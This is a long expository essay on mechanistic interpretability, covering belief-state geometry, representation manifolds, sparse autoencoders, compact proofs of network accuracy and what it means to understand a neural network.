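If the probabilities start out equal, seeing an A changes them to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Allowing for a possible move changes these to 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. If the next letter is B, we multiply them by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, which gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009. Dividing by their sum gives the third row of the table.

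| Letters seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, we can draw them as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Four states would need a tetrahedron. Each of the three possible letters maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. The next letter does the same to all three copies, so after many letters the possible beliefs form a fractal of copies within copies.

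In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of this process. They fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct belief states. The mapped points closely resembled the predicted fractal, including on inputs held out from the fit. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

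The fractal does not by itself show that the network represents belief states. In this process, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief state through a linear formula, so a network that represented only its next prediction would produce the same fractal. Shai and colleagues' second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ, and several of its 36 belief states predict the same next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. For this process, though, the geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

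Neither experiment shows how the network updates its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that transformers first form related but different fractals. They linked these fractals to the limits that the transformer's design places on updating.

Language models can also form such geometry for a process that appears only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them newly designed. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear probes could then recover the belief states, with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. When the researchers set the activity along the probe's directions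 to match the correct belief, predictions stayed about as good as before. Setting it to match an unrelated belief made them much worse.

Qwen3.5-9B's own predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a method that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found better predictions in its activations than in its output, so the model doesn't seem to use all the information it has. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, often predicted no better than a method that uses one letter.

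*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) distinguishes belief geometry from concept geometry, which is the arrangement of the values themselves. The weekday circle is a concept geometry, since each day has its own position even when there is no doubt about which day it is.

### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

A belief can also concern continuous quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the model's activations moved along a smooth, curved path. When they varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with a mean of 500, the activations moved along another such path.

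Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Moving the activations along the straight line toward those for 700 produced the right mean but a much wider spread. Moving them along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

Bell curves don't require this bend. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the logit of a number $x$ should be $\mu x/\sigma^2-x^2/(2\sigma^2)$, up to a constant. Averaging these logits for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the logits for a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation. The bend must therefore come from how the model represents the distributions, perhaps from the rescaling before the logits or from inaccurate logits far from the mean.

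The two curves don't give a complete map either. Sarfati and colleagues added the shift for the mean to the shift for the spread to predict activations for other combinations, but the predictions did not match the measured activations. The model also differs from a simple ideal observer that assumes one fixed bell curve. If 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 are followed by 300 numbers with a mean of 700, that observer predicts a mean of about 392. Llama's predicted mean moves quickly to the new value, while its predicted spread first widens and takes about 300 numbers to recover. This behavior is reasonable if the source of the numbers can change.

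### Scoring rival shapes

A researcher who expects a circle can often find a view of the data that looks like one. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compares several shapes by the same measure. Each shape is a hypothesis about how far apart any two labels should be. If dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, a line puts those two days 1 apart, and a circle puts them at the same point. The cluster hypothesis puts labels in the same category at the same point and labels in different categories 1 apart.

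For each hypothesis, the method finds a linear projection $W$ of the activations $x_i$ into three dimensions that best matches the specified distances $d_{ij}$. It then calculates the stress on examples not used in the fit:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i-Wx_j\rVert-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

Calendar dates fitted a circle best, lengths of time fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, and cities fitted a sphere better than a flat or cylindrical shape. The best shape also depended on the question. After the same sentences about people and dates, the model's activations at the end of the prompt formed a circle if the question was who did something first, but clusters if it was who was born in spring.

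Many of the scores are close, however. On the scale $-\log S$, where higher is better, the sphere scored 2.29 in Llama-3.2-3B and the runner-up 2.12. Tiblias and colleagues had to resample their data 500 times to separate some of the hypotheses. Near-ties occur partly because each hypothesis gets its own projection, and a curve that bends through several dimensions can look like a line in one projection and a loop in another. Randomizing the labels does lower the score sharply. In the same model, the score for a linear arrangement of durations fell from 2.17 with the real labels to 0.47 with randomized ones. But the real labels were logarithmically spaced, which may have favoured the logarithmic line.

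Adding noise along the directions found for dates lowered the model's accuracy, even when there were only two of them, while the same noise in random sets of fewer than 100 directions had no detectable effect. This is evidence that the model uses these directions, but not that the points form a circle rather than some other shape, because noise in these directions would lower accuracy whatever shape the points formed. The method also can't find a shape that nobody has proposed.

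### Curves among overlapping features

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes the need to propose a shape, although the researcher still has to supply labels. The method treats an activation as the sum of a point on an unknown curve and everything else the model represents. For release years, it first looks for the smooth function of the year that a linear probe can predict best, then for the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If $f_1, f_2,\dots$ are these functions and $u_1,u_2,\dots$ the directions that encode them, the curve is

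$$\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+u_2f_2(z)+\cdots$$

for the year $z$. If the years lay on a circle, the method would find a sine and a cosine without anyone suggesting a circle.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b's representations of the names of 29,503 songs, films and books. The best-predicted function was close to the year, and combinations of the first five roughly separated the decades, though probes explained only 34% to 44% of their variance. For 17,381 places in the United States, Modell found a curved surface, and many of the functions picked out individual states.

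Adding a large multiple of $\phi(z)$ to the activation at the end of a title made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of $z$. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and fell sharply after layer 15. Some target years worked much better than others. Modell notes that the largest models may need tens of thousands of examples. The method assumes that the rest of the activation is independent of the year, which is doubtful for songs and films because styles and artists change over time.

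In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) look for shapes without using labels. They record which items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are active together. Items that cover neighbouring parts of a curve are often active together, while those for distant parts almost never are. The researchers then fit a model from the physics of magnets that gives each pair of items a positive or negative coupling, and group items with strong couplings of either sign. In artificial data, the groups matched the known shapes. In a language model, the method recovered some shapes the researchers already knew and suggested new ones. The method is less reliable when items respond to several unrelated things.

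### One curve or many detectors?

Sparse autoencoders tend to cover a circle, such as that of the weekdays, with many items, and a small calculation shows why. On a circle of radius 1, an autoencoder whose activations can't be negative can rebuild every point from four items, pointing up, down, left and right, with at most two active at once. It can do the same with twelve items spaced 30° apart. The activations for a point add up to as much as 1.41 with four items but at most 1.04 with twelve, so training that penalizes this sum favors twelve.

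The settings matter here, as they did for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. In Bhalla and colleagues' artificial data, a small group of items best captured a whole shape when about four items could be active at once. With fewer, the shape was split among unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant items covered the same points. The language model autoencoders they examined mostly mixed the two kinds of description. This may explain why changing a single item often steers a model poorly, since the change pushes the activation off the curve.

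For the character count, ten features reconstruct the curve closely, with two or three active at a time and slight kinks near each feature. Both descriptions are therefore correct, but the curve explains the comparison with line width more simply. Describing the comparison with features requires a weight for every pair of a count feature and a width feature, while the curve requires only a rotation and an offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of using features a "complexity tax".

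However, they could not have started with the curve. Their first attempt, which did not use features, failed partly because they didn't know that the model represents count and width separately. They also found no geometric description of how the model chooses the next word, so they relied on features alone for that step.

Researchers can also mistake separate features for one continuous object. Prieto and colleagues warn that features which often occur together can form a circle that looks like a single feature. Weekdays in Llama may be an example, since points between the weekdays are unnatural for the model. Character counts are a better candidate for a continuous description, because the ten features cover 150 values and most values fall between them.

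The same problem affects searches for belief states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several detectors can form a triangle by covering different contexts, without representing any mixture of possibilities. If so, position in the triangle should predict the relevant outcome no better than the best single detector does. The paper tested candidates in pretrained language models with this comparison and with interventions, and only one group of features passed both tests.

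## How much of a network can exact descriptions cover?

Most of the exact descriptions in the preceding sections cover a small part of a network, such as ten curve detectors or 28 neurons in one layer of Llama. Researchers often rate a description by the share of variance it explains. This doesn't show whether the missing part matters, because an unexplained 5% could be harmless noise or could decide the answer on some inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, which is whether the description allows a short proof that the network is accurate.

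### Descriptions as short proofs

The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on every possible input. This requires no understanding of the network, but it is slow, and impossible for most networks. A good description should make the proof shorter. For example, if a network treats large groups of inputs alike, one calculation can cover a whole group.

A real network only approximates its description, so the proof also has to allow for the difference. Gross and colleagues assume that everything unexplained takes the most harmful values possible, which makes the test harsher than an ordinary ablation. An answer counts as guaranteed if the network would still get it right under that assumption. The share of guaranteed answers is a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and the proof's length is measured by the number of operations needed to compute that bound. A vague or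 mistaken description leads to a long proof or a low bound.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention head and no neurons. On average, they get 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs right.

They all work in roughly the same way. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so 50 gets the highest logit.

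The team wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this description to different degrees. The table gives averages for three of these strategies over the 151 networks.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.999 |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Pairs of numbers, with the worst case for the rest | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |

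Checking inputs with only three different numbers is enough because the head's output is a weighted average. Suppose the network picks 30 from both 5, 5, 30, 12 and 20, 20, 30, 12. Apart from small effects of position, the head's output for 5, 20, 30, 12 lies between its outputs for those two inputs, so the network must pick 30 there too. Checking only these inputs reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 points.

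The proof in the table that needs the least computation groups together all the numbers well below the largest one and assumes that copying any of them does as much harm as copying the worst. The networks are as accurate as before, but this proof can guarantee only 70% of their answers.

Some of the loss comes from adding up worst cases that can't occur together. One part of the calculation might do the most harm when a certain input number is 3, and another part when the same number is 60, but a quick proof includes both worst cases. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by separating each part's average from its variation. Without that step, the guarantee would be 35% for about the same amount of computation.

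Under the same proof strategy, the guarantees also tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the description more closely. But even for these tiny networks, the description is incomplete. The proof in the table that needs the least compute leaves about 8,000 quantities unexplained, compared with 16,000 for the middle one and a billion for the proof that checks every input. The researchers found no way to bound the copying step with little compute, so the proof still has to compute the full 64-by-64 table of numbers for that step.

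### Permutations and modular addition

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare their own account with the older coset account of networks that combine permutations of five objects. For each trained network, they built an idealized version that follows their account exactly. In the idealized network, the correct answer leads the others by the same amount for all 14,400 pairs of permutations, so they only had to run it once. They then calculated, for each pair, how far the real network's logits could be from the idealized ones. If the difference is smaller than the lead, the real network must be right on that pair.

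The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. This speed-up is modest but would grow with the size of the group. For 45% of the 100 networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The results fell into two clusters, with guarantees near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks on which the proof failed don't fit the account, so the failures helped to find gaps in it.

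The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. This may reflect a poor proof rather than a flaw in the account, because someone has to translate an informal account into a proof, and a wasteful translation can produce a low guarantee even when the account is useful. A high guarantee is still strong evidence for a description.

For modular addition, earlier work had shown what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but had confirmed it by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, looked for the reason why the neurons produce the right waves. They studied networks with fixed attention that add modulo 59 using the Pizza algorithm. The neurons closely follow Gromov's condition, with a phase $\varphi$ in the input weights and $2\varphi$ in the output weights, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. With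 $w=2\pi k/59$ as before, the sum over the neurons of one frequency is close to the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)\Big)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right side is the wave that peaks at the correct answer. The neurons estimate the integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles. A neuron's phase determines its rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width.

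In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the rectangles miss the true area by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. A proof that requires little computation gives upper bounds on the error of between 48% and 70%. These bounds are more than ten times the real error, but they still guarantee something because they are below 100%. The proof assumes that the curve moves away from each rectangle as steeply as it can, and always in the direction that increases the total error. In reality, the rectangles cover too much of some stretches of the circle and too little of neighbouring ones, so the errors partly cancel. The researchers could see this cancellation but had no efficient way to calculate it.

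Part of what the Pizza formula leaves unexplained did turn out to have a pattern. The formula accounts for 86% of the variance in the network's logits, while the Clock formula accounts for 98%, even though the fixed attention rules out the Clock's multiplication. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fainter wave of twice the frequency in most neurons. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\,\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

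which supports the correct answer most strongly when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest.

### Small errors without a pattern

Leftovers with no pattern are harder to handle in a proof. In the networks that find the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices of weights. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix in one network and multiplied what remained. This remainder changes the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7, so the remainder is mostly harmless.

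However, a compact proof should avoid steps that take a lot of computation, such as multiplying the matrices, and estimates that skip this multiplication are far too high.

| How to bound the effect of the remainder | Bound |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply them and use the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Combine the most that each separate matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
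| Combine the overall sizes of the separate matrices | 2,732 |

The last bound is equivalent to changing a number by about 390, although the inputs only go up to 63.

The bounds are so high because random errors usually cancel, but a worst-case proof must allow for the case where they all add up. Each entry in the product of the four matrices is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. If every term is randomly 1 or −1, the sum is typically about 181 in size, while the worst case is 32,768. Each further matrix of the same width multiplies the ratio of the worst case to the typical case by about 5.7. In a network with dozens of layers, errors that are negligible in practice could therefore make every guarantee useless.

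Gross and colleagues found a more careful way to combine the errors, which kept the guarantee at about 32% without multiplying out the attention matrices. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why small errors don't build up, and propose arguing about the typical case instead of the worst one. That would be easier, but it would not rule out a rare input on which the errors do build up.

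### Most patterns have no short description

A compact proof needs a short description, and we can show by counting that most conceivable features don't have one. Consider a neuron that is either on or off for each of 1,000 number tokens, which gives $2^{1000}$ possible patterns. We can store any description as a string of bits, whether it is an English sentence, a formula or a computer program. There are fewer than $2^{980}$ strings shorter than 980 bits, and each can describe at most one pattern. The share of patterns with such a description is therefore less than

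$$\frac{2^{980}}{2^{1000}}=\frac{1}{2^{20}}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

Listing whether a neuron is on or off for each of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 bits. Fewer than one in a million of the possible patterns has a description under 980 bits. Even if a description may be wrong about 100 tokens, fewer than one pattern in a million has a description under 515 bits.

By comparison, there are only 500,500 rules of the form "remainder $r$ after division by $d$" with $d$ up to 1,000, so 19 bits are enough to pick one. A short description doesn't have to be mathematical, though. If a neuron fires on only ten of the tokens, listing them takes about 78 bits.

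A network's design allows random patterns. In a layer with at least 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings of 1,000 tokens can be linearly independent, and a single neuron can then fire on any subset of those tokens. Training makes random patterns unlikely because they don't help on new inputs. The modular addition networks, for example, could not have learned to answer unseen questions if the answers followed no rule. Text also has regularities that training can pick up, such as the seasonal words that lead a network to arrange the months in a circle.

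Some features may still have no short formula. Language models store many arbitrary facts, such as that 747 is an aircraft and 911 an emergency number, and no formula for such facts is likely to be much shorter than a list of them. A pattern may also have a short description that nobody can find. The output of a good random-number program looks random even though the program is short, and no general method can find the shortest description of every pattern. We therefore can't use the counting argument to work out what share of a trained network's features have exact descriptions.

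### What the successes have in common

The networks with compact proofs have at most one layer of attention and one layer of neurons. For each of their tasks, all the inputs can be listed, between 3,481 and about 17 million, and a rule gives the right answer for each input. Each task also has a known regularity that allows one check to replace many. In modular addition and permutations, this regularity is a symmetry, while in finding the largest number, it is the order of the numbers and the fact that their positions don't matter.

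Language lacks most of these advantages. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts, and no rule gives the correct next word for each. Exact descriptions of language models have worked best on tasks with built-in symmetry, such as addition and calendar calculations. The helix describes numbers well in addition problems but falls short even when a model only has to repeat a number.

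According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models is that researchers have so far written them by hand. The paper favours crosscoders over ordinary sparse autoencoders for these proofs because a crosscoder uses one set of features for several layers.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that automate a different kind of proof for vision models. They search for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts, and prove that it agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This guarantees more than testing individual images does, but only within the chosen region. The proof can hold even if no one can describe what the circuit does.

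### What stays unexplained in large models

We can roughly estimate the remainder in a language model by replacing a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model gets. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer with one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often made the damage look small by reporting the change in loss, but the last improvements in loss take the most computing power, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda largely agreed in a reply, but added that converting loss into computing power correctly is hard.

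These estimates are two years old, and newer autoencoders may do better. However, recent evidence also shows a substantial gap between autoencoders and the original network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used formal verification to calculate limits on how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate a layer's neurons, could differ from GPT-2 over a region of inputs around a given sentence. The gap tended to grow in later layers. At least this much remains unexplained, because someone still has to interpret the dictionary items.

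Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers should study the neurons themselves instead of such stand-ins. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

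Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder in neurons to how they grow during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's top examples would look like a mixture of unrelated things to someone who didn't know this history.

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. More importantly, a neuron can have one recognizable job and still lack a description precise enough to predict its activations. A reader could also count the Llama neuron whose label concerns the word "and" as understood without knowing that it picks out sums ending in 1. The audits are good evidence that words can describe more of a large model than researchers believed in 2023, but they don't measure how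 much of it formulas can describe.

Weak activations are also a problem for worst-case guarantees. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when researchers at Cammarata's company, Goodfire, removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. So a description of the strongest 8% could explain most of the model's performance on ordinary text. But a small average increase in loss could hide a large increase on unusual inputs, and one reason to study models' mechanisms is to anticipate what they do in unexpected situations.

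Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team, announced that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. That team's main long-term aim had been to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

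Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but many of the reasons for the change concern urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and researchers increasingly have to find out why a model misbehaved. The change is therefore evidence that a full explanation isn't close, but not that it is impossible.

Anthropic has had more success turning activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. This works on any activation, including those for which nobody has a formula. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions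 for being true or readable, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

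## Does an exact description amount to human understanding?

Every artificial neural network has an exact description, because the list of its weights determines its output for every input, but this list explains very little. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write that nobody they know feels they grasp how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, although researchers can inspect every number in it. The modular addition network with modulus 113 has 57,856 weights in the connections from its neurons to its logits alone, and we could read them all without realizing that the network uses waves.

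The Fourier formula for the modular addition network must therefore offer something that the weights don't. The weights are more exact than the formula, so exactness can't be its advantage. Philosophers of science have proposed several candidates for what the advantage could be. This network is a good test of those proposals because few networks have a formula as well supported by evidence.

### Shorter descriptions

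Lillicrap and Kording suggest that understanding requires a compact description. They point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for playing Go well. They expect image-recognition networks to be as hard to summarize as Go, because much of what these networks learn is arbitrary, like the fact that clowns often hold balloons.

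The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld also links understanding to compression. According to the summary of his idea in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), we understand a set of observations if we have an explanation that is shorter than the data and lets us reproduce the data or predict more of it. The Fourier formula does very well by this standard, since five frequencies and five weights account for 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits.

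However, "it adds modulo 113" is an even shorter description. It predicts the network's answer for every pair, but it would also be true of a stored table of sums. A useful explanation must also compress the steps inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness and require an explanation's intermediate results to match the network's activations at each layer. The Fourier formula meets this condition well for the embedding and the output weights. The match is less certain between them, where later researchers found midpoints in places that should contain added angles according to the Clock algorithm.

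Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. A longer description can also give us a better understanding. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston lists seven ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a line, a speed and the best straight-line approximation to a curve. One definition is enough for practical purposes, and the shortest description would leave out the other six, but a student who knows all seven understands derivatives better. Similarly, someone who can think of modular addition both as adding angles and as finding midpoints knows more than someone who has only the shorter formula.

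### Predicting without calculating

The philosopher Henk de Regt proposes a different test, which he calls intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing an exact calculation. The list of weights fails this test, because the only way to get a prediction from it is to run the network.

Someone who knows the Fourier formula can make several predictions about the modular addition network at a glance. Adding 1 to $a$ and subtracting 1 from $b$ should leave the logits almost unchanged, because they depend on the sum. Deleting frequency 20, which the network doesn't use, should do no harm. Deleting one of the five frequencies it does use should make the network less confident but not wrong, because the other four waves still peak at the correct answer. The ablations by Nanda and colleagues are consistent with the predictions about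 confidence.

It is harder to see how much each deletion matters. Suppose the five waves have equal weight, so that the correct answer scores 5 with all five and 4 after one is deleted. We can then calculate its lead over the closest wrong answers.

| Frequency deleted | Closest wrong answers | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 steps away | 2.41 |
| 14 | 22 steps away | 1.46 |
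| 35 | 24 steps away | 1.44 |
| 41 | 48 steps away | 0.99 |
| 42 | 39 steps away | 1.10 |
| 52 | 16 steps away | 0.76 |

Frequency 52 matters most because its wave gives the answers 16 steps away a score of −0.65, while the other four give them positive scores. If we multiply the scores by 3 to get logits, deleting frequency 52 lowers the probability of the correct answer from over 99% to about 81%. The real network's waves don't have exactly equal weights, so its numbers would differ somewhat.

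Few people could predict the contents of this table without calculating, but practice helps. An engineer who works with waves every day might guess that the answers 16 steps away are a problem, since $14\times16$ and $42\times16$ are both close to multiples of 113. The result of De Regt's test for a given formula therefore depends on the skills of the person using the formula.

### "What if" and "why"

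The table lets us answer "what if" questions. According to the philosopher James Woodward, a good explanation makes this possible by identifying what the outcome depends on and how it would change if those things were different. The description "it adds modulo 113" is perfectly accurate but doesn't meet this requirement, because we can't use it to predict what would happen if we deleted part of the network.

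Explanations also answer "why" questions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as their main purpose. From the formula, we can tell that the network answers 2 when the numbers add up to 115 because every wave completes a whole number of turns over 113 steps. But we can't tell why it uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The task can't explain the choice of any single frequency. To see why, relabel every number by doubling it modulo 113. Correct sums stay correct, because $a+b=c$ implies $2a+2b=2c$. However, a wave with frequency 14 in the new labels has frequency 28 in the old ones:

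$$\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot14\,(2n)}{113}=\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot28\,n}{113}.$$

If the table of sums gave frequency 14 an advantage, it would give 28 the same advantage. Multiplying by other numbers extends the argument to all 56 frequencies. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five of them. Some combinations separate the answers better than others, but each has equally good counterparts that use different frequencies.

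These particular frequencies must therefore result from the random starting weights and the random selection of training pairs, not from the table of sums. The competition between frequencies that He and colleagues described shows how a small initial advantage could determine which ones the network ends up using. Explaining why this network uses these five would require tracing them back to its own starting weights. Why there are five frequencies rather than, say, twenty is a separate question that also remains open.

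Lillicrap and Kording would say we should have started with training. The code that defines and trains a network can be under 100 lines long, and researchers understand it much better than the network it produces. It is also more useful to someone who wants to build a different network. These are good reasons to study training, but we also need to study the trained network, because nobody can tell from the training code what deleting frequency 52 would do.

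How complete an explanation has to be also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. The list of frequencies is enough for someone who wants to stop the network from adding, but guaranteeing every answer also requires a limit on the errors that the formula leaves out, as in the compact proofs of the previous section.

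### Building the network by hand

Lillicrap and Kording also suggest a practical test. If we had a good language for describing trained networks, we could use it to write code that constructs a powerful network without training. In 2019 they knew of no such language for image recognition or Go.

Researchers have since passed a version of this test for small parts of networks. Cammarata and colleagues built their curve detectors by hand, and Gromov wrote down weights for a network that adds modulo any number. The test is demanding because a builder has to specify every weight, and a label like "curve detector" doesn't provide any of them.

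The test must require the builder to use the same kinds of parts as the network, because a one-line program can add modulo 113 without showing anything about how a network does it. The result must also resemble what training produces, as Gromov's weights do.

Even then, a person can follow a recipe without understanding it. A student could type Gromov's formula into a computer and get a working network without knowing why the unwanted waves cancel. The ability to answer "what if" questions about changes to the design seems to be a better sign of understanding than the ability to build it. For instance, the student could work out whether the network still adds correctly when the neurons cube their inputs instead of squaring them. It doesn't, because $(x+y)^3$ contains $x^2y$ and $xy^2$ but not $xy$.

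### Only for people who know the mathematics?

In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on why the United States should keep funding mathematics, Park (2026) argues that researchers could decode the modular addition network only because they already knew enough mathematics to recognize its Fourier structure. The network was also much simpler than current models.

One objection is that a formula that makes sense only after years of training is, for most people, no easier to understand than the list of weights. Those people include nearly everyone whom a language model's decisions might affect, so calling the result "human understanding" is an exaggeration.

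A more troubling objection is that researchers tend to find the structures they already know, so the successes so far may reflect their education as much as what networks contain. A network could have many equally regular patterns that belong to branches of mathematics nobody in the field has learned, or that nobody has invented yet, and these would probably look like noise. Thurston makes a similar point about mathematicians, writing that "people see what they are tuned to see."

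Past research on these small networks gives this objection some support. In the dispute about permutations, for example, each team found the kind of structure it was looking for, which was representations for one team and cosets for the other.

In the most extreme case, a model relies on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no amount of effort or explanation could make understandable to people. They propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weak form holds that people can understand most of what matters in a model's behaviour, and whose strong form holds that they can understand everything that matters. They argue that the weak form has to be true for this kind of research to succeed, but they present it as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. The modular addition network is not much evidence for it either, since it turned out to use a concept people already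 had.

Recognition matters less once someone has proposed a pattern, because researchers can then test it by removing it from the network. Deleting frequency 52 raises the loss whether or not the person deleting it knows Fourier analysis, and a researcher who wrongly saw waves in a network would find that removing them made no difference. Some methods, such as Modell's, also reduce how much a researcher has to guess in advance. If such a method found a circle, someone would still have to recognize its two curves as a sine and a cosine, but this is easier than spotting them among thousands of weights.

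The objection about readers is partly a matter of degree, because every label requires some background knowledge. "Cat" helps only people who know English and know roughly what a cat is. Mathematical descriptions also vary a lot in the background they require. A person with school trigonometry can follow 5 + 4 modulo 7 by hand, but the account of networks that combine permutations requires some university algebra. It would be more accurate to say that some of these descriptions can be understood by more people than others, rather than to classify them as understandable to humans or not.

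### Technical terms become familiar

One reply to the objection about readers is that unfamiliar terms become familiar. Gabor's function began as a specialist idea in communication engineering, but by 2020 Olah and colleagues could use "Gabor filters" as a category of neurons in a vision network, alongside "colour contrast" and "curves". Vision researchers can picture the stripes without thinking about the exponential function, much as most people can picture an ellipse without thinking about its equation.

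Thurston describes the same process in mathematics. The word "group" replaced a long phrase about a system of substitutions, and "manifold" replaced several lines about coordinates and determinants. He says such names may or may not have given experts new insight, but they made it much easier to communicate the insights experts had. He also warns that technical language is alive only to those who use it.

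A familiar name can also give a false sense of understanding. Someone may recognize a Gabor filter from a picture but not know that stretching it along its stripes makes it much more selective for the stripes' angle. By de Regt's standard, a person understands the filter if they can see roughly why this happens.

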